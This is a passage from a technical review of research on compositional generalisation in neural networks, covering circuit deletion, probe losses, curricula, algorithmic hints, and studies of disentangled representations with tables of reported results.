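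Lepori and colleagues also trained one network on two tasks that share an intermediate value. Both tasks need *a* mod 29, while Task 1 also needs *b* mod 31 and Task 2 also needs *c* mod 23. They located a circuit for each value and deleted it, then compared the effect with that of erasing the value by amnesic probing. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy afterwards.

| Value removed | Circuit deleted: Task 1 | Circuit deleted: Task 2 | Value erased: Task 1 | Value erased: Task 2 |
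|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, needed by both tasks | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| b mod 31, needed by Task 1 only | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| c mod 23, needed by Task 2 only | 48 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

Deleting the circuit for the shared value disabled both tasks, which suggests that the network computes it once and reuses it. Deleting the circuit for b or c impaired both tasks, but mainly the one that needs it, so the separation is only partial. Erasure disabled both tasks in every case, so it didn't reveal this structure.

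The method also found a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Deleting the circuit made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with more distracting nouns than the sentences used to find it. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the researchers found no circuit for this agreement.

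These experiments identify parts of a computation but show little about how the network combines them. Lepori and colleagues couldn't replace one value with another and check whether the answer changed as the intended algorithm requires, because they did not know how several circuits in one block combine to produce its output.

### Networks with the same accuracy and different parts

In their earlier study *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues applied their deletion test for separate parts to two types of convolutional image network and a small version of the language model BERT. Of 30 networks trained from scratch, 29 exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on their task. The researchers left out vision transformers, which never got above 90 per cent.

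Despite this uniform accuracy, the networks varied in how they divided the tasks internally. In image networks that had to combine the number of shapes with whether they touch, a separable subnetwork detected touching, while the detector for number was more spread out. BERT models pretrained on general language had more consistently separate parts than those trained from scratch, even though the latter solved the same tasks almost perfectly. Pretraining made no clear difference for image networks.

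The researchers chose the settings that produced the largest separation on validation data, which biased the search somewhat towards finding separate parts. Their results are good evidence that such subnetworks exist, but weaker evidence of how separate the parts are in a typical network. The results also don't show whether networks with separate parts generalise better to new combinations.

### Shared neurons and shared functions

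Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, looked for reuse across ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on all ten operations and on compositions of them. For each operation, they searched for a circuit, a small set of neurons that could reproduce the network's behaviour with every other neuron fixed at its average value. They measured reuse by how many neurons two circuits share and by how accurately the circuit for one operation performs another.

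Two circuits can share most of their neurons without being able to perform each other's tasks. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting each contain about 16 per cent of the neurons, and any two of them share about 60 per cent of theirs. Random circuits of that size would share only about 16 per cent. But the reversing circuit gets just 1 per cent of swaps right and no shifts.

Copying gives better evidence of reuse. The circuit for repeating a string twice also copies strings with 90 per cent accuracy, and the circuit for swapping does so with 65 per cent accuracy. The copying circuit can't repeat a string and performs only 16 per cent of swaps correctly. We would expect this if repeating and swapping included copying as a step, though their circuits could also be able to copy without using that ability to repeat or swap.

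Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits. On the "echo" operation, which repeats only the last symbol of a string, the repeating circuit got 6 per cent of problems right and the reversing circuit none, but their union got 78 per cent. However, repeating a string and then reversing it does not produce an echo, and the full network had already learned to echo almost perfectly. The union therefore probably restored part of an existing skill instead of composing two others. Mondorf and colleagues similarly suggest that merging shifts the activations towards a subtask the network can already solve. The merger also reduced accuracy on reversing from 96 to 10 per cent.

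### Decodability and success on new combinations

None of these studies compares decodability with success on held-out combinations across many networks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, did so with an artificial family of tasks. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed set, and a module is a matrix of weights Θ_k. The vector z specifies which modules the task uses and how strongly. For an input x, the correct output is

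$$f_z(x) = \Omega\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k z_k \Theta_k x\Big)$$

where Ω is a fixed readout shared by all tasks. A standard feedforward network receives x and a description of the task, and it has to learn what the modules do and how to combine them. The held-out tasks use familiar modules in new combinations.

More training tasks and larger networks both improved results on held-out tasks, provided the training set covered the modules well enough. Redhardt and colleagues then trained a linear decoder to recover z, the constituents of the task, from the hidden activations. They scored the decoder by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

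In the most striking case, the network's only description of the task was a set of example inputs and outputs. A linear decoder couldn't recover the constituents from this description (R² = −0.23), but it could from the network's third hidden layer (R² = 0.90). The network was not trained with any loss for making the constituents linearly decodable. Its R² on held-out tasks was 0.97.

Decodability also tracked success closely when the researchers varied the training conditions. They held out between 12.5 and 99 per cent of the tasks and fitted a line predicting success on those tasks from decodability. The line explained at least 94 per cent of the variation for every number of components they tried. When they varied the size of the network instead, the line explained between 84 and 93 per cent, depending on how they described the task to the network.

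### What the correlation leaves open

Redhardt and colleagues prove that constituents can be decoded from a network that answers accurately enough, provided the tasks are sufficiently different. Suppose a network answers correctly with probability above 1 − δ over all tasks and inputs, and any two tasks have different answers on more than a fraction 2√δ of the inputs. Some decoder can then recover the constituents with probability at least 1 − √δ. For example, if the network is right more than 99 per cent of the time and any two tasks differ on more than 20 per cent of inputs, the decoder succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. Readable constituents may therefore be a result of generalisation rather than its cause, so finding them in a network that generalises does not show that a probe loss would help.

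The theorem guarantees a decoder because the network's answers reveal which task it is performing. This would also be true of a network that had memorised every task separately, so the theorem provides no evidence about the mechanism. It does not guarantee that the decoder is linear, so the linear codes that Redhardt and colleagues observed need further explanation. One possibility is that linear codes make the modules easier to combine.

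Decodability and success may also have a common cause, since Redhardt and colleagues changed the amount of data and the size of the network, and either change could improve both outcomes. They also tested four image generators on prompts such as one for a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. Across types of prompt, decodability explained between 49 and 76 per cent of the variation in success. But the same types tended to be difficult for all four models, and a difficult prompt could make the concepts harder both to decode and to combine.

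The strongest evidence that decodable constituents are not enough for generalization comes from networks that received z directly. The constituents were perfectly decodable at the input, but some of these networks still failed on held-out tasks, and in those networks the constituents became less decodable in deeper layers. Keeping them decodable in deeper layers might help, but testing this would require changing decodability while holding the data and network size fixed.

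### Showing the subtasks first

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, held the size of the network and the individual examples fixed, and changed how they grouped the examples. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Their task was to compute

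$$y = b^{\,a^x} \bmod 59$$

for hidden values of a and b that the model had to infer from examples. The natural intermediate value is aˣ mod 58, because the answer depends on the exponent only through its remainder after division by 58.

In the curriculum condition, each sequence began with examples of aˣ and then of bˣ, followed by the full task. In the comparison condition, the sequences contained the same kinds of examples with the same weight in the loss, but no sequence combined subtasks with the full task. The researchers trained both models on 80 per cent of the pairs (a, b) and tested them on the rest.

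Linear probes could decode the intermediate value and b from the model trained with the curriculum while it worked on the full task. Decoding worked best in the fifth and sixth of eight layers, which suggests that the last layers combined the values. The curriculum model also made far fewer errors than the comparison model on the first question of the full task, before it had received any example of that task. The comparison model had no information about a and b at that point.

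To check whether the model relied on the subtasks, Lee and colleagues showed it subtask examples for one pair (a, b) and then tested it on the full task for a different pair. Models with a short block of full-task examples failed and did not improve as they saw more of these examples. This is good evidence that they used what they had inferred from the subtasks, but it does not establish that they used the particular values the probes decoded. Lee and colleagues call their evidence about the mechanism correlational and recommend direct interventions on the hidden states.

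Composition may not depend on readable intermediate values. After enough examples of the full task, the comparison model also reached high accuracy on unseen pairs, though it made more errors than the curriculum model and the intermediate values were less decodable from its hidden states. It may have used another algorithm, or encoded the values in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some curriculum models appeared to mix strategies. When the sequence contained four examples of each subtask and sixteen of the full task, the intermediate values were easy to decode at the first full-task question and much harder to decode afterwards.

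### Feature dictionaries for a known circuit

Researchers can learn more from labelled features when they already know the circuit. GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers had already traced this behaviour to particular attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others use this information to copy the remaining name to the output.

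Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described the activations in this circuit with three labelled attributes: the name to be output, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "the output name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximated the activation a(p) for a sentence p as

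$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{output}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where ā is the overall average and each u is the vector for the attribute's value in that sentence. These vectors form a supervised feature dictionary. The researchers wanted a standard for judging sparse autoencoders, which are networks that look for features without labels.

They tested whether the dictionary captures what the circuit uses. GPT-2 could still do the task when they replaced its activations with sums of dictionary vectors, and did much worse when they removed those sums from the activations. They also subtracted the vector for one name, added the vector for another, and compared the model's prediction with its prediction after they swapped real activations between sentences. They then broke down the attention scores into interactions between features. Most interactions were close to zero,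 and the few large ones matched the known circuit.

This is stronger evidence than decoding alone, because it links specific features to the computation that uses them. But the labels only determined which activations to average, and GPT-2's weights never changed. Makelov and colleagues also took their three attributes from the earlier analysis of the circuit, and found that the choice of attributes mattered a great deal. A developer who supervises internal representations would have to choose the features first, hoping that training produces a circuit that uses them.

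## Small networks trained to compute stated intermediate values

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with four attention heads in each layer, to multiply two four-digit numbers. It wrote the eight digits of the product, starting with the last. The supervised intermediate value was the total that a person works out for each column when multiplying on paper.

### The running sum in long multiplication

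The running sum ĉ_k for column k, counting from the right and starting at 0, consists of the digit products a_i b_j with i + j = k and the carry from the column before. It determines both the digit c_k that the network has to write and the carry r_k for the next column:

$$c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

In 8331 × 5015, for example, column 3 contains 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. Adding the 1 carried from column 2 gives a running sum of 49. The network has to write 9 and carry 4 into column 4.

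Trained only on problems and answers, the network got about 99 per cent of products wrong but about 81 per cent of individual digits right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end. It never learned the four in between, even when Bai and colleagues extended training from 13 epochs to 60. The twelve-layer network also failed to learn the middle digits.

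The probe loss acts on two of the four heads in the second layer. If w_h is the linear readout for head h and o_{h,k} is the head's output at the step that produces digit k, the full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(w_h^{\top} o_{h,k} - \hat{c}_k\big)^2$$

The two-layer network still learned the outer digits first, but then learned the rest from the outside in and reached 99 per cent accuracy. A linear readout can add separately encoded digits but can't multiply them, so the layers before the readouts must have learned to multiply.

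### What remains downstream of the running sum

Only the last feed-forward block and the output layer come after the supervised heads, and they only have to turn a number between 0 and 350 into its last digit.

A two-layer transformer can't pass each total on to the next column, although the name "running sum" suggests it does, because the second-layer heads read only what the first layer produced. When the network computes column 4, it can read the 9 it wrote for column 3 but not the total of 49 that the 9 came from, so it has to recompute the carry from the digit products. No part of the network therefore combines two supervised values.

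The experiment also doesn't test held-out combinations. The 1,000 test problems came from the same distribution as the 80,800 training problems. About one problem in 100 has a 7 in the tens place of one number and an 8 in the hundreds place of the other, so the training set contains roughly 800 examples of this pairing and of every other one like it. A stricter experiment would leave some pairings out of training.

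Bai and colleagues did not test whether the network's answer depends on the supervised value either. One way to test this would be to copy the output of the two supervised heads from a problem with a running sum of 27 into the problem above. If the answer depends on that value, the digit should change from 9 to 7. It might not change, because the other two heads in the second layer have no readout and could supply the answer on their own.

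### Removing the written working step by step

Bai and colleagues compared this network with one of the same size that learned multiplication by a different method, which Deng and colleagues had developed. At first, the training text contains the working as well as the answer. For 12 × 34, the working is 48 + 360 (408), which gives 12 × 4, then 12 × 30, then the total so far. After every epoch, the researchers delete eight more symbols from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer are left and the network has to do the whole calculation in its hidden states. The network trained this way solved all the test problems.

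This method computes its loss only at the output, with no targets for hidden states, so it directly trains all the weights, including those that combine intermediate results.

In the trained network, the attention heads form a tree. Each head in the first layer attends mainly to one digit of a and one digit of b, and different positions in the text store different pairs. The second layer reads the pairs used to compute each digit of the answer. For example, to write digit 2, it reads from the position of b₂, where one first-layer head has attended to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. It also reads from the position of b₀, which stores a₂ and b₀, and the position of c₀, which stores the two pairs from column 1 used for the carry.

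The tree shows which digits the network combines, but not where it multiplies them. A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, and some nonlinear step must turn this sum into a product. Two other results support the view that the network performs the full calculation. A linear probe decoded the running sum much more accurately from its hidden states than from those of a network trained only on answers. Changing a single input digit affected the output digits that depend on it, whereas in the answer-only network, early input digits did not affect the middle digits of the answer.

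The network with the probe loss developed a similar tree and a second-layer head that attends to all the necessary digits at once. This comparison is based only on attention patterns, and Bai and colleagues describe the two mechanisms as similar but not necessarily the same.

The written working multiplies all of a by one digit of b at a time, so its intermediate values are row totals, but the attention tree in the final network gathers digit pairs by column. Training on row totals therefore seems to have produced a circuit organised around column sums. The researchers probed only for column sums, so the network may compute row totals as well.

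### Counters for translating commands

*Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, by Jiang and Bansal, tests held-out combinations in SCAN. Their small transformer had to predict two additional sequences, both of which are counters. For example, the command "walk left thrice" becomes "turn left, walk" three times. The first counter, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, gives the number of repetitions still to come. The second, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, gives the number of actions left in the current repetition.

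In one split of the data, the training set contains "jump around left thrice" and "jump opposite left twice", but never "around left" together with "twice". Without the counters, the network often answered such a command with the actions for a similar training command, for instance by repeating the movement three times instead of twice. On three such splits, it translated between 3 and 8 per cent of the test commands correctly without the counters. With both counters, it averaged 99.9, 90.1 and 98.2 per cent over five runs.

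The next table gives its percentage accuracy on development data with each counter alone. In the length split, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in training.

| Extra targets | First split | Second split | Length split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Repetitions left | 16.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Actions left in this repetition | 43.2 | 14.2 | 24.6 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

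Supervising both counters helps far more than the sum of the effects of supervising each alone. This makes sense because a network that tracks how many repetitions remain must also track where each one ends. A developer who supervised only one counter could easily conclude that the method hardly works.

Accuracy also depended on where the supervision was applied. To predict the first counter, the network uses an extra attention step that starts from one of its decoder states. Accuracy on the third split was 100 per cent when that state came from the first decoder layer, but only 51 per cent when it came from the final layer. In both cases, accuracy on the counter was the same as accuracy on the actions. The final-layer version therefore failed to learn the counter, and there is no sign that it learned the counter but did not use it. Jiang and Bansal suspect that late states mix in so much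 context that the meaning of single words such as "twice" is hard to isolate.

They infer from such matching accuracies that the actions depend on the counters, but did not intervene to check. An intervention would be easy because the network feeds its predicted counters back in as input at the next step. One could change a 2 to a 1 halfway through and see whether the network stops one repetition early. The feedback also makes the counters work like written notes, so the experiment is closer to the theorem of Wies and colleagues than to a pure probe loss.

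Adding examples without counters made the results worse. Trained on 418 commands (5 per cent of the total), all with counters, the network got 97.8 per cent of the first split right. Trained on all 8,365 commands, with counters for only 418, it got 72.7 per cent. Jiang and Bansal think the extra commands encouraged it to memorise whole commands. But the extra commands had placeholder symbols in place of counters, so the network may instead have learned a second way of translating that doesn't use counters.

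The benefit was less reliable where the counters didn't represent the withheld combination. The second split also withholds commands of the form "X after Y twice", which join two instructions, but the counters only track progress within one. Accuracy on this split ranged from 80 to 100 per cent across the five runs.

### What guided attention changes inside a network

In their lookup-table experiment, Hupkes and colleagues trained both groups of networks to output the intermediate string, but only the group with supervised attention learned to apply two tables in a new combination. In *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019) trained five networks with this supervision ("guided") and five without it ("unguided") on the same task to find out how they differ. All ten had the same architecture, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder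 that writes the output.

Every guided network scored 100 per cent on withheld combinations of familiar tables, while the unguided ones scored 16 to 25 per cent. The hardest test combined two tables that had appeared only on their own in training. Guided networks scored 69 to 97 per cent on it, and unguided ones at most 6 per cent.

A linear probe on the encoder's hidden state identified the current table with 100 per cent accuracy in guided networks and 98 per cent in unguided ones. The guided networks concentrated this information in fewer units. Two of their 512 units were enough for nearly full accuracy, compared with 35 in the unguided networks. The difference was larger in the decoder's gates, which control how much new information enters its hidden state. There the probe identified the table perfectly in guided networks but only about half the time in unguided ones (chance is 12.5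 per cent). The unguided networks failed on new combinations even though their encoders represented the parts well. The gate results suggest that the guided decoders used the table's identity, but probing can't confirm this because it doesn't intervene on the network.

Baan and colleagues also swapped components between trained networks, froze the transplanted part and retrained the rest. The table shows accuracy on the hardest test.

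| Network and training method | Transplanted part | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | None | 82 |
| Guided | Encoder from an unguided network | 17 |
| Guided | Decoder from an unguided network | 12 |
| Unguided | None | 1 |
| Unguided | Encoder from a guided network | 2 |
| Unguided | Decoder from a guided network | 2 |

The fifth row is directly relevant to probe losses. The decoder received its input from a compositional network's encoder, but training on outputs alone still did not teach it to compose. We would expect this if good upstream representations don't determine what the downstream weights learn. However, the decoder started from weights that had memorised the training set, and Baan and colleagues retrained it with a small learning rate, so a new decoder might do better.

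A further experiment kept only the 5 per cent of units with the strongest weights. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent, but 20 epochs of retraining raised it to 93 per cent. A very small network can therefore implement the compositional solution, although the original guided networks relied on more of their units.

The choice of attention target also matters. When Hupkes and colleagues forced unguided networks to concentrate their attention without specifying where, they found no similar improvement. On longer chains of tables, the guided networks' attention became diffuse and their accuracy dropped quickly. When the researchers supplied the correct attention weights directly, performance was almost always perfect, even on very long chains. The networks could apply the tables in sequence, but had not learned a rule for moving their attention that worked at greater lengths. Neither study tested whether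 replacing an intermediate string inside the network would change the final string accordingly.

### Hints for textbook algorithms

The largest body of evidence on supervised intermediate steps comes from neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains networks to carry out known algorithms such as sorting or finding shortest paths. Its standard benchmark, CLRS-30, covers 30 algorithms and provides the true values of each algorithm's variables at every step, which it calls hints. In quicksort, for example, the hints include the left and right pointers, as *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) explains. The network applies the same layers once per step, predicts the next hints from its hidden state and takes its predictions into the following step. The loss adds up the errors on the output and on all the hints:

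$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_t L_{\text{hint}}^{(t)}$$

The network uses the same weights at every step, so the loss on hints also trains the computation that follows each supervised state. Hints should therefore work better than a probe loss in an ordinary layered network, but their results are mixed. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) found that hints mostly lowered accuracy on test data that differed from the training data.

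Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared several training methods on 18 of the algorithms. They trained networks on inputs of up to 16 elements and tested them on inputs of 64, which measures generalisation to larger inputs rather than to held-out combinations. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the tasks.

| Task | No hints | Hints | Hints plus invariance loss | No hints, modified network |
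|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 68.5 | 32.1 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| Binary search | 93.2 | 74.6 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of points | 40.8 | 46.5 | 72.2 | 42.2 |
| Ordering items by their dependencies | 84.3 | 87.3 | 96.6 | 94.6 |

Networks without hints scored higher than networks with ordinary hints on 12 of the 18 tasks, although many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The modified network in the last column still decodes values at each step and feeds them into the next, but no loss specifies what these values should be. It also ignores the positions of elements where the answer doesn't depend on position. It scored higher than the networks with ordinary hints on 14 tasks. Some of the benefit that researchers might attribute to hints may therefore come from the extra computation they add.

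The third column shows that hints can be very useful when combined with another loss. The method, Hint-ReLIC, changes parts of the input that don't matter for the current step and trains the network to represent the step in the same way as before. In bubble sort, for instance, a comparison of two elements should not depend on the others. This added loss constrains what a step may depend on, while an ordinary hint specifies only its result. Hint-ReLIC scored higher than the modified network without hints on 14 of the 17 tasks for which both have a score.

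Hints can fail because a network learns to predict them as a separate task. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that when a network predicted intermediate orderings as hints for insertion sort, those orderings had little connection to its final output. Networks trained without hints determined nearly all of their output in the first few steps, apparently by processing many elements in parallel. Insertion sort, which moves one element at a time, may therefore be an unnatural algorithm for them to learn.

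Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, examined the same algorithm more closely. Insertion sort takes each element in turn and swaps it leftwards past larger ones until it reaches its place. They trained the standard CLRS network with hints for 1,000 training steps. The output loss dropped quickly, while the hint loss hardly fell. They then applied the output decoder to the hidden states before the algorithm had finished. After four steps, 32 of 64 sequences already decoded as fully sorted, whereas insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every one of them. Longer training might lower the hint loss, since 1,000 training steps is short and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova allowed up to 10,000. But both studies found networks that compute the output in a different way from the one their hints describe.

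### Supervised states that carry the whole computation

Networks can ignore hints because their hidden states also carry a lot of other information from one step to the next. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a network that can't ignore them. Each position in the sequence holds a number and one of six labels for its current role, such as the element being inserted. After every step, the network converts its hidden states back into these labels and discards the rest. An additional node receives information from the whole sequence and sends a signal to every position. It has to detect when the current element has reached its place, so that the next insertion can start.

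The training loss covers the labels and the numbers at every step. It also includes a probe loss in the strict sense, in which a linear readout predicts from the additional node's hidden state whether the current insertion continues. The network doesn't need this readout after training. With the probe loss, a network trained only on sequences of 16 numbers correctly sorted all test sequences of 16, 64 and 128 numbers. When trained without the probe loss, the same network sorted none of them correctly, even though it still had targets for every label and number.

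This is strong evidence that a probe loss can supply a signal that the rest of a network needs. The researchers performed no swaps, but the architecture is evidence that the signal is used causally. Information that the insertion is complete can reach positions far from the current comparison only through the additional node, so the network could not have succeeded without it. The result is less informative about composition. The rule for updating a label depends on a few labels, the results of local comparisons and one signal, and sequences of 16 numbers probably cover nearly all the cases that matter. Longer sequences would then require more steps but hardly any new combinations. The network also had a direct target for the result of each update and received the comparisons already computed.

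*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports a related comparison, also on larger inputs, using a recurrent transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. Supervising its continuous hidden states at each step worked better than training it to write out its reasoning, but accuracy slowly declined as the inputs grew. When the network also converted the supervised states into discrete values between steps, it could run for longer without accumulating noise.

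The same study randomly corrupted some hidden states during training so that the network would learn to correct errors. The network learns to undo these changes, whereas in a swap test its output should follow the new value.

If the whole computation must pass through a supervised state, later steps have to use that state, but they can still use it to look up memorised answers. In the digit task, a network could reduce its hidden state to f(a) and g(b) and discard everything else. The 80 pair units could then no longer bypass these values, but similar units after this state could store one answer for each pair of values seen in training. They would again have no answer for a held-out pair.

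## Networks that are given the correct features

Researchers can test the downstream part of a network on its own by supplying the intermediate values. In the digit task, they would feed f(a) and g(b) directly into the network, so training on the 80 pairs would only have to produce the adder. If the network still failed on the 20 held-out pairs, a training method that only produces f(a) and g(b) could not be sufficient for that network and training set, because the network already had those values.

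The conclusion holds only for the setting tested. The same values might work if they were encoded differently or passed to a different downstream network. A probe loss can also have effects beyond making a value available, for instance when the same weights operate before and after the supervised state.

### Drawing a bump at a given position

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, applied this design to a drawing task. The network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to output a greyscale image of N × N pixels with one blurred spot, a Gaussian bump, centred at that position. If σ is the width of the bump, the pixel in column u and row v should have the value

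$$I(u,v) = e^{-(u-x)^2/2\sigma^2}\cdot e^{-(v-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The first factor depends only on x, so on its own it would look like a vertical stripe. The second depends only on y and would look like a horizontal stripe. A compositional circuit could therefore compute the two stripes and multiply them.

The researchers excluded a square block of positions in the middle of the image from training. In other runs, they excluded a block of the same area in a corner. Training still included every value of x and every value of y, but none of the combinations inside the block.

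The researchers encoded x and y in separate input units. For 28 × 28 images, a one-hot code has 28 units for x, exactly one of which is on. A local-bump code also partly activates the neighbouring units, and a ramp code represents x with a single unit whose activation grows with position. They also tried a positional code. The network was a decoder, which turns a short code into an image. It had four convolutional layers and about 315,000 weights.

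The decoder failed with all four codes. With some of them it could draw a bump that straddled the edge of the held-out block, but further in it consistently drew several bumps instead of one. Fully connected networks gave similar results.

### Superposed training images

The extra bumps were not random. If the network had to draw a bump in the centre, it tended to reproduce training images with about the right x and the nearest available y, together with images that had about the right y. To test this, Liang and colleagues ran the decoder D on the code for x combined with the average of all training codes for y, and then the other way round. The sum of the two images was close to what the network drew for the held-out position:

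$$D(x,y) \approx D(x,\bar{y}) + D(\bar{x},y)$$

This is the additive form that Lippl and Stachenfeld derived for kernel models on unseen pairs, but here it appears in a trained convolutional network. The researchers also measured how much the images drawn for held-out positions overlapped with those drawn for training positions. The overlap roughly followed the rule that two images are similar if their positions share either coordinate. Correctly drawn bumps would not follow this rule, because two narrow bumps in the same column don't overlap if they are far apart.

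Liang and colleagues then measured how separately each layer responds to x and y. For a layer with activations h, let g_xx and g_yy be the squared lengths of ∂h/∂x and ∂h/∂y, and let g_xy be the product of these two vectors. The factorization score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx}+g_{yy}}$$

The score equals 1 when changing x and changing y move the activations in perpendicular directions, and ½ when both changes move the activations along the same line by the same amount. The score fell gradually from layer to layer, as did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. The score fell more sharply in shallow networks with the ramp code. The task doesn't require this decline. A correctly drawn bump away from the edges scores 1, because shifting it sideways and shifting it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions.

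Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to this loss of factorization, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for superposition. The convolutional networks strongly distorted the held-out block, but the fully connected networks also failed, even though they seemed to distort it in the opposite way. In a side experiment, they trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, the network drew something close to a blend of the images at 160 and 200 degrees, even though its internal representations showed no significant deformation.

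### Two changes that restored composition

The first remedy changes the architecture. The network has a separate N × N image for each value of x and each value of y, 2N in all, and its later layers combine these images. Liang and colleagues built each image as a sum of products of a row profile and a column profile, and added two penalties to the loss. An entropy penalty favours images made from few products, and a variance penalty favours flat profiles. A stripe needs only one product, with one flat profile.

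Without the penalties, the network with this architecture had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on held-out ones. The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly. The variance penalty alone helped much more, but it raised the error on training positions. With both penalties, the network had the lowest error on held-out positions and stayed accurate on the training positions. Its success therefore depended on penalties that favour the right kind of building block for this task.

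The second remedy changes the training data but not the decoder. The researchers added 2N images of single stripes, one for each value of x and one for each value of y, with the other coordinate set to −1. A network trained only on stripes drew both stripes for a held-out position, forming a plus sign. It had learned to add the stripes, but nothing in its training data required multiplying them. As the researchers added bumps from outside the held-out block, the network also learned to draw proper bumps inside it. Its early layers contained stripes, and its later layers contained spots where the stripes cross.

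Adding stripes to the training images also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. To reach 90 per cent accuracy in position, networks trained only on bumps needed roughly N³ scaling in the number of images, where N is the image width. With stripes, about 7N bumps and 2N stripes were enough, or about 250 images at N = 28. Doubling the image width would therefore require about eight times as many images without stripes, but only twice as many with them. However, the accuracy measure depends only on the location of the most extreme pixel, so a plus sign with its crossing in the right place also counts as correct.

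Both remedies give the network the two factors as patterns in the output space, which matters when choosing what to supervise. A probe loss on the coordinates x and y would not help the failing decoder, because its input already contains them. A loss that required an early layer to contain the two stripes would add a new constraint. Liang and colleagues did not test such a loss, and they don't claim that their remedies apply to every task. In a more complex task, a developer may not know which patterns would correspond to the stripes.

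### Disentangled codes and new combinations

A representation is disentangled if each factor of variation, such as the position or size of an object, has its own units. Researchers had long hoped that disentangled representations would let networks handle new combinations of these factors. Much of the evidence comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs), where an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Some VAEs have an extra loss term that encourages disentanglement.

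In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of VAE on images of simple shapes and varied how many images they left out of training. In the easy condition, they divided the range of each of five factors into three parts and withheld one of the 243 resulting combinations, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner. In the hard condition, they withheld all squares on the right-hand side, about a sixth of the images. The networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

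Every network passed the easy test and failed the hard one, regardless of how disentangled its code was. A decoder that received the true factors directly, with no encoder, did the same. Its average error was lower, but it still didn't draw the missing squares. Networks with disentangled codes tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen at that position, while those with entangled codes drew a blob. The networks may have passed the easy test only because the missing images were similar to the many that remained. Montero and colleagues suggest that a network may also need a mechanism for binding the factors together while keeping them independent.

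In their next study, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained encoders to output the true factors of each image, without generating any images. This tests the upstream half of internal supervision alone. On withheld combinations, the predicted factors became more variable and shifted towards combinations from training. This problem doesn't arise in the digit task, because a and b arrive in separate inputs and the network can compute f(a) without using b. In an image, shape and position together determine the same pixels, so supervising a value on training inputs may fail to produce the correct value on new combinations. The downstream layers would then receive incorrect features.

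In the same study, networks could draw unseen combinations of floor colour and wall colour, which affect different pixels, but failed on combinations of shape and position, or shape and colour. When two factors control separate parts of the output, a network can learn each part without learning how the factors interact.

The architecture also affected the results. A spatial broadcast decoder copies the code to every location in the image and adds that location's coordinates, so the network can compare each pixel's position with the target. With this decoder, the network could draw circles in a central block withheld from training, similar to the block on which the decoders of Liang and colleagues failed. But it failed again when the images contained squares and triangles and training excluded only squares from the centre.

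Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, tested how easily a simple model can use disentangled codes. They trained VAEs without labels on a tenth of the images and froze them. They then fitted a linear readout for each factor using a few labelled images, 500 in one main comparison, and tested the readouts on the unseen combinations of factors in the other nine tenths. More pressure towards disentanglement made the results worse, and standard measures of disentanglement did not correlate with performance. Readouts from layers before or after the disentangled code often worked better than readouts from the code itself.

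These readouts predict one factor at a time, so the experiment tests whether each feature can still be read out in new combinations, not whether a network can combine the features. The pressure towards disentanglement also restricts how much information passes through the code, which could explain some of the decline. Xu and colleagues got better results from autoencoders that had to encode each image as a short sequence of discrete symbols, provided the readout used the layers around the symbols instead of the symbols.

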